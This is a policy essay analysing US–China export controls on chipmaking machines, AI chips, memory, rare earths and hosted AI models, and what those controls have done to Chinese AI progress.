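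The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, targets these machines. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking countries 150 days to match American restrictions. If they did not, the Commerce Department could extend US jurisdiction to foreign machines that contain American technology. The original text would also have ended servicing of restricted machines already in China. Washington took a milder form of this approach in 2022, when it applied the foreign direct product rule to Russia and exempted countries that adopted similar controls.

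The sponsors argue that their bill would hold ASML to the same rules as its American competitors. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, says Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and eventually drive ASML out of the market. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, thinks no other link in China's AI supply chain is as easy to control as DUV lithography, according to IO+.

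Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, expects the opposite effect. He warned that the bill would probably speed up Chinese work on rival machines, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays Western news agencies. ASML has an obvious commercial interest, since it expects China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 sales. Fouquet and Moolenaar both expect China to try to replace ASML, but they disagree about whether it would succeed sooner with ASML's machines or without them, and nobody has good evidence on that yet. A ban on repairs would hurt Chinese factories soonest, but it would also give their engineers a reason to take the machines apart and learn to maintain them.

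The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passes, his government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU. He also complained that the United States lets some advanced AI chips go to China while asking its allies for stricter controls. The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online quoted the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, as saying that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" (*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026).

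The Dutch are in a stronger position than TSMC was in 2020, though perhaps not by much. Washington could stop ASML's production by withholding the light sources it gets from California, but that would also hurt the chipmakers on which the American AI industry depends. Fines, or penalties on ASML's American business, would be more believable threats.

China has also made it riskier for companies to comply with foreign sanctions. In April 2026 its government issued regulations that allow countermeasures against what it regards as unlawful foreign jurisdiction. According to IO+, foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions face heavy penalties. ASML could therefore break one country's law or another's whatever it decides about a service contract in China.

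Quarrels like this have a Cold War precedent in CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that such a regime tends to grow, which weakens enforcement and tempts members to defect, and that CoCom failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. Miller's history suggests that leaks did not make the controls useless. He cites a 1985 CIA study that found the Soviets regularly copied American microprocessors but stayed about five years behind. Stolen designs were of limited use to factories that could not mass-produce them.

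### Disagreement inside Washington

A state also needs institutions able and willing to use its authority. The United States has the laws and a specialized agency, but its officials disagree about how much to let companies sell. Miller (2025) described one camp in the Trump administration that wanted tighter limits for national security and another that wanted American chipmakers to keep their market share. The second camp won in December 2025, when Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

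Nvidia has lobbied hard for that outcome. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) credits its chief executive, Jensen Huang, with persuading Trump almost single-handedly to enforce the existing controls loosely. With White House support, the company also got the Gain AI Act removed from the annual defence bill in 2025. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, the Republican senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million on that campaign. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports a similar effort by the two companies against the export-control provisions in the next defence bill.

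Gjesvik objects that the theory assumes companies will obey governments. For AI chips, a related objection is that Nvidia can comply with every rule and still greatly influence what the rules are.

That influence shrank in November 2026, when Huang briefly lost his job over spying allegations and new reports of chip smuggling appeared. Reiners thinks the MATCH Act had looked unlikely to pass until then. CNA reported in *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for limiting chip exports to China.

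On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed, agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and comparable chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

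None of the three was law on December 4, although Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years. Reiners expects that even if they pass, the White House will have discretion over how strictly to apply the MATCH Act. That gives the Dutch some hope of relief under Trump, but a later president could enforce the law harshly.

### China's rare-earth controls

China answered American tariffs in April 2025 by requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets that contain them. China refines nearly all of the world's supply of several of these elements, and within weeks some foreign carmakers had stopped production lines for lack of magnets. In May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted that restriction in July, after the two governments agreed to ease supplies of both magnets and software. The United States had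 used a chip control to obtain magnets, which is coercion in the sense used earlier.

Applicants for the Chinese licences had to explain who would use the material and for what. Beijing could therefore learn about foreign supply chains while rationing the material, so licensing gave it some of the panopticon effect as well as the chokepoint effect.

On October 9, 2025, ten days after the American rule on affiliates, China announced much wider controls. They covered five more elements and, for the first time on this scale, goods that foreigners made outside China. One provision required a Chinese licence for certain foreign-made products, such as magnets, if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. The comparable American threshold for China is usually 25 percent. Another provision covered rare-earth products made abroad with Chinese technology, even if the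 ore came from elsewhere, much as the foreign direct product rule does for American technology. Chinese officials would also decide case by case whether to license supplies for making advanced chips.

Beijing had planned to enforce the rules on foreign-made goods from December 2025, but suspended the October measures for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. The United States suspended its affiliates rule in return. In November 2026 China extended its pause to January 10, 2027, as AsiaOne reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licensing system stayed in place throughout. Because the rules on foreign-made goods have never been enforced, it is unclear how many companies abroad would have obeyed them. But just by threatening to enforce them, Beijing won a concession on American export controls, which it did not get for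 Huawei.

Farrell and Newman had already described the change in *The Weaponized World Economy*, an August 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that the United States was beginning to experience the kind of economic coercion it had used on others. They compared the moment to the early nuclear age, when the United States lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons and had to think about how other countries would use theirs. In their account, China had studied American methods and built the laws and agencies to copy them, while the Trump administration was weakening the agencies that the United States would need. Europe had chokepoints such as ASML but lacked the institutions to use them quickly.

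China has long had what the 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence" calls a hub, and it now also has the institutions to use it. China refines most of the world's supply, which gives it jurisdiction over that supply, and since 2020 a national export-control law has given its commerce ministry the power to withhold it.

In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) argues that American chip controls will nevertheless stay effective longer than China's rare-earth bans. A rare-earth ban does most of its damage at the start, because it raises prices, which pay for new mines and refineries elsewhere, as they did in Japan after a dispute with China in 2010. Western countries have the ore and invented much of the refining technology. A ban also hurts Chinese magnet makers, who buy the same materials. Chip controls can be aimed more precisely, and by the time a rival catches up with one generation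 of chips, the leaders have moved on to the next.

The argument about refining is convincing over about ten years. It helps Washington less in the short term, because Camba expects the new projects to weaken China's advantage only by the early 2030s, with slower progress for heavy rare earths such as dysprosium. Camba also treats the two sides unevenly, citing Western spending on substitutes as evidence that China's leverage will fade but treating Chinese spending on chips mainly as a burden on China. Both kinds of control give the target a reason to invest. Chips are harder to replace than refined metals, which favours the United States, but Camba concedes that this advantage also depends on coordination with allies.

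## What chip controls have done to Chinese AI

The American controls are meant to work in steps. Without the best chipmaking machines, Chinese foundries make fewer and slower chips, developers have less compute, and their models should be worse. The evidence for the early steps is strong, but it is much harder to show that the controls have held back Chinese models.

### Machines

SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes its most advanced chips without EUV machines by exposing each wafer several times with DUV light. Gilli and colleagues write that this method is hard to scale and becomes less competitive at five nanometres and below.

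Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips reaches about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this roughly twofold lead through 2030.

Defects also limit how large a chip can be. In the simplest model, the share of working chips is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. At an illustrative 0.3 defects per square centimetre, about 14 percent of chips measuring 6.65 square centimetres would work, compared with 30 percent of chips measuring 4. Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two chips of about 6.65 square centimetres each, and its Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 4. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller chips because it now depends more on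 SMIC. Many of the larger chips in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC, despite the American ban.

A Chinese EUV machine would remove the problem. Gilli and colleagues cite reports from December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped a Chinese laboratory build a prototype by reverse-engineering older machines. The prototype reportedly generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Gilli and colleagues accept that taking machines apart helps engineers learn about components faster and reveals some design choices. But it does not teach them to control small errors in temperature, vibration or alignment. The parts must work together within tolerances that are often smaller than an atom, and one such error can spoil the output.

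An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs extensive installation, calibration and service (Liu 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*). Epoch AI does not expect China to produce such machines until after 2030.

### Chips and memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million. The gap in compute is much larger because Nvidia's chips are faster. Huawei's chips would provide as much compute as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia's would provide as much as 23 million. Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

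The tightest limit on Huawei in 2026 is memory. Epoch AI built its estimate from the memory that Huawei could get:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16 percent of these chips use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Even the 16 percent may be too high, because *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping its own without naming a source.

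Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce about 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM and would pair each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much compute. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times and the gap in compute per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, leaving Nvidia about 100 times ahead. More Chinese memory would help Huawei, but Nvidia's chips would improve faster than Huawei's, partly because SMIC cannot match TSMC's processes.

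These forecasts cover only Huawei. Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips, though they compete with Huawei for the same Chinese memory. The forecasts also leave out Huawei's software problems, which make its position worse. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

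### Models

Chinese models are only months behind American ones, despite China having so little domestic compute. On an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. In DeepSeek's own tests, it had matched American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent on CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

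*How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They trailed the best closed models by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. The private results are probably the better guide, because developers can prepare for a public test and its answers can leak into training data.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up.

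A week after Kimi K3's release, British and American government testers found that it was far worse at hacking than the best American models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software flaws, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison reflects what those models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

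*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier by December. A lag of three to eight months fits most of this evidence, though the gap is wider in cyber tasks.

Part of the puzzle comes from using Huawei's output in one year to measure China's compute. Chinese developers can use much more than that, since they also have older Nvidia chips and rent others abroad. Pham and Scholten's estimate of each country's high-end AI compute implies an American lead of about five to one. A single leading model also needs only part of a country's compute.

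Efficiency probably explains some of the rest. A follower can copy methods that work without repeating the experiments that failed. DeepSeek V4 also cost less to use than the closest American model in five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons, but those comparisons use the developers' own prices, which are weak evidence of what training cost. American companies can adopt published methods too, so efficiency narrows the gap only where Chinese developers find more savings or copy them quickly.

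Chinese developers may also learn from American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The Decoder suggested that this may explain Kimi K3's weak results on cyber exploits. The idea is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against requests for exploits, so their answers would give a copier little to learn from. But a developer that did less training on hacking would get the same result. Chip controls cannot stop distillation, although a developer that depends on it will find it hard to take the lead.

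The shortage of compute is easier to see once a model has users. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity. Releasing the weights let other organizations run the model on their own computers. The controls may therefore be hurting Chinese companies' customer numbers and revenue more than their models' test performance. The measurements cannot show how large the gap would have been without controls, because they all start in 2023, after the October 2022 rules.

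### The H20 and H200 sales

By agreeing to license chip sales to China, the United States moved from withholding chips to testing whether it could use them for coercion. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the US export limits of October 2023. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the chip, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to the deal over rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chip.

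The much faster H200 had a similar reception. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington eased its licensing policy in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25 percent tariff on them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. But Beijing restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending its approval. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

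An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had roughly two-thirds of the compute that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026. Beijing kept them out while Chinese companies were short of compute. It may have been bargaining for something better, but its policy also protected Huawei's market. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

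The sales added little to American leverage. An offer to restore supply gives leverage only if the target government wants the supply back, and in this case Chinese companies wanted it more than Beijing did.

### Rented chips and what Washington can see

Smugglers can bring American chips and memory into China through intermediaries in other countries. But Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers could supply to it, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, and the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion.

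Renting chips abroad lets Chinese companies use them without importing them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring companies to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, although American technology companies may get exceptions. The rule also makes it harder for data centres anywhere to give Chinese companies remote access, and for Chinese chip designers to work with TSMC. It took effect immediately, the week President Trump was due to visit China. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce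 rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had resisted action on Megaspeed for months.

Licences and cloud records could give Washington some of the panopticon effect. Licence applications can reveal buyers and their purposes, as they do for China's rare earths, and a cloud company knows who rents its chips and for how long. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that governments can monitor compute better than data or algorithms, because large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of power. They discussed an international chip registry, reports from cloud companies on large training runs, and ways to monitor workloads without exposing private data.

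The US government can see much less of the chip trade than it could see of payments through SWIFT's records. Banks send a message for every payment, whereas a chip leaves its maker once and can then change hands. Nobody outside Huawei seems to know where all of its HBM comes from. Megaspeed's case suggests a different weakness, since Bessent complained that officials knew about the problem and failed to act.

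### Export controls on AI models

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government also controlled access to finished models. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials had heard of a way around the models' safeguards that would unlock their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone.

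A second letter, on June 26, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. The department ended the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick said the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that a licence was no longer needed.

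The legal basis for the restrictions was uncertain. Commerce had often used private letters to restrict chip exports, but never this broadly (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). Mayer Brown adds that three of the department's advisory opinions had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and that a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the restrictions and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

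A government can cut off access to a hosted model much faster than it can stop a chip factory by withholding supplies, and the June letter cut off users in allied countries without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that states without a frontier developer should negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a hedge. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so American restrictions on allies could help Chinese developers win users.

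### How using a chokepoint wears it away

Farrell and Newman predict that coercion drives states out of a network. Whether a state leaves depends on how the cost of a replacement compares with the expected loss from a cut-off. Suppose losing foreign chips would cost a country $100 billion, and building its own industry would cost $30 billion more than importing. If the country thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a cut-off, the expected loss is $10 billion, so it keeps importing. If sanctions on one of its companies raise that chance to 50 percent, the expected loss rises to $50 billion, so it builds its own industry.

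The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger developed a fuller model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024). Economies of scale make the dominant supplier cheaper and its rivals poor substitutes, which gives the dominant state power over its customers. Customers can protect themselves by diversifying, but they give up some of the gains from trade. When many countries diversify without coordinating, the world economy fragments more than is good for them. The model also implies that power rises steeply as a state approaches control of the whole supply, so even a modest alternative can remove a good deal of leverage. That fits the H200 case, where Beijing could turn chips away although Huawei's output was tiny compared with Nvidia's.

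The controls also give Chinese suppliers customers they would otherwise struggle to win. Epoch AI describes how developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips expose faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix. This process has only begun, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

*Lithography War* (2026), by @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, makes a similar argument about machines. Chinese factories have about 350 of ASML's immersion DUV scanners, so they have little reason to try an unproven local model. If ASML had to stop servicing the scanners, as the Senate version of the MATCH Act might require, Chinese toolmakers could take them apart and, more importantly, collect the data they generate in operation. Gilli and colleagues' argument about know-how partly supports this, because engineers would learn far more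 from a working fleet than from one dismantled machine. But it suggests that learning from the fleet would be slow without ASML's help.

CoCom weakened in other ways during the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* explains that CoCom's lists kept growing because civilian industry supported the Soviet military, Washington also used the controls to punish Soviet behaviour, and American politicians competed to look tough. In the 1970s American officials began to restrict manufacturing know-how as well as finished goods, which made it harder to separate military from civilian trade. Members also broke the rules. In 1987 American investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union milling machinery that helped make its submarines quieter.

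The article argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not absorb the technology it obtained, and that Chinese companies are much better at this. DeepSeek and Huawei are good evidence for the second claim. Because of this difference, the CoCom record is a poor guide to how long controls on China will hold.

### Delay as a goal

Supporters of the controls can accept most of this and still favour them, because even temporary denial can be useful. Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain had a stake in the answer, and the CIA soon found that the Soviet military was catching up faster than expected. But a lead of a few years, renewed with each generation of technology, can be valuable. Like Camba, @lithos_graphein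 thinks time favours Washington, because the chips China can make today will become obsolete.

The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The lag of three to eight months in Chinese models is short by comparison, and nobody knows how much of it the controls caused. The delay matters more if the compute shortage also limits how many people and companies can use Chinese AI, as it did for Moonshot.

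Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that China may pursue its own chips whether or not Washington sells to it. If so, much of the damage to American leverage has already happened, and relaxing the chip controls would not undo it. The same reasoning is grounds for caution about cutting off goods and services that Chinese factories still prefer to buy from abroad, such as ASML's repairs.
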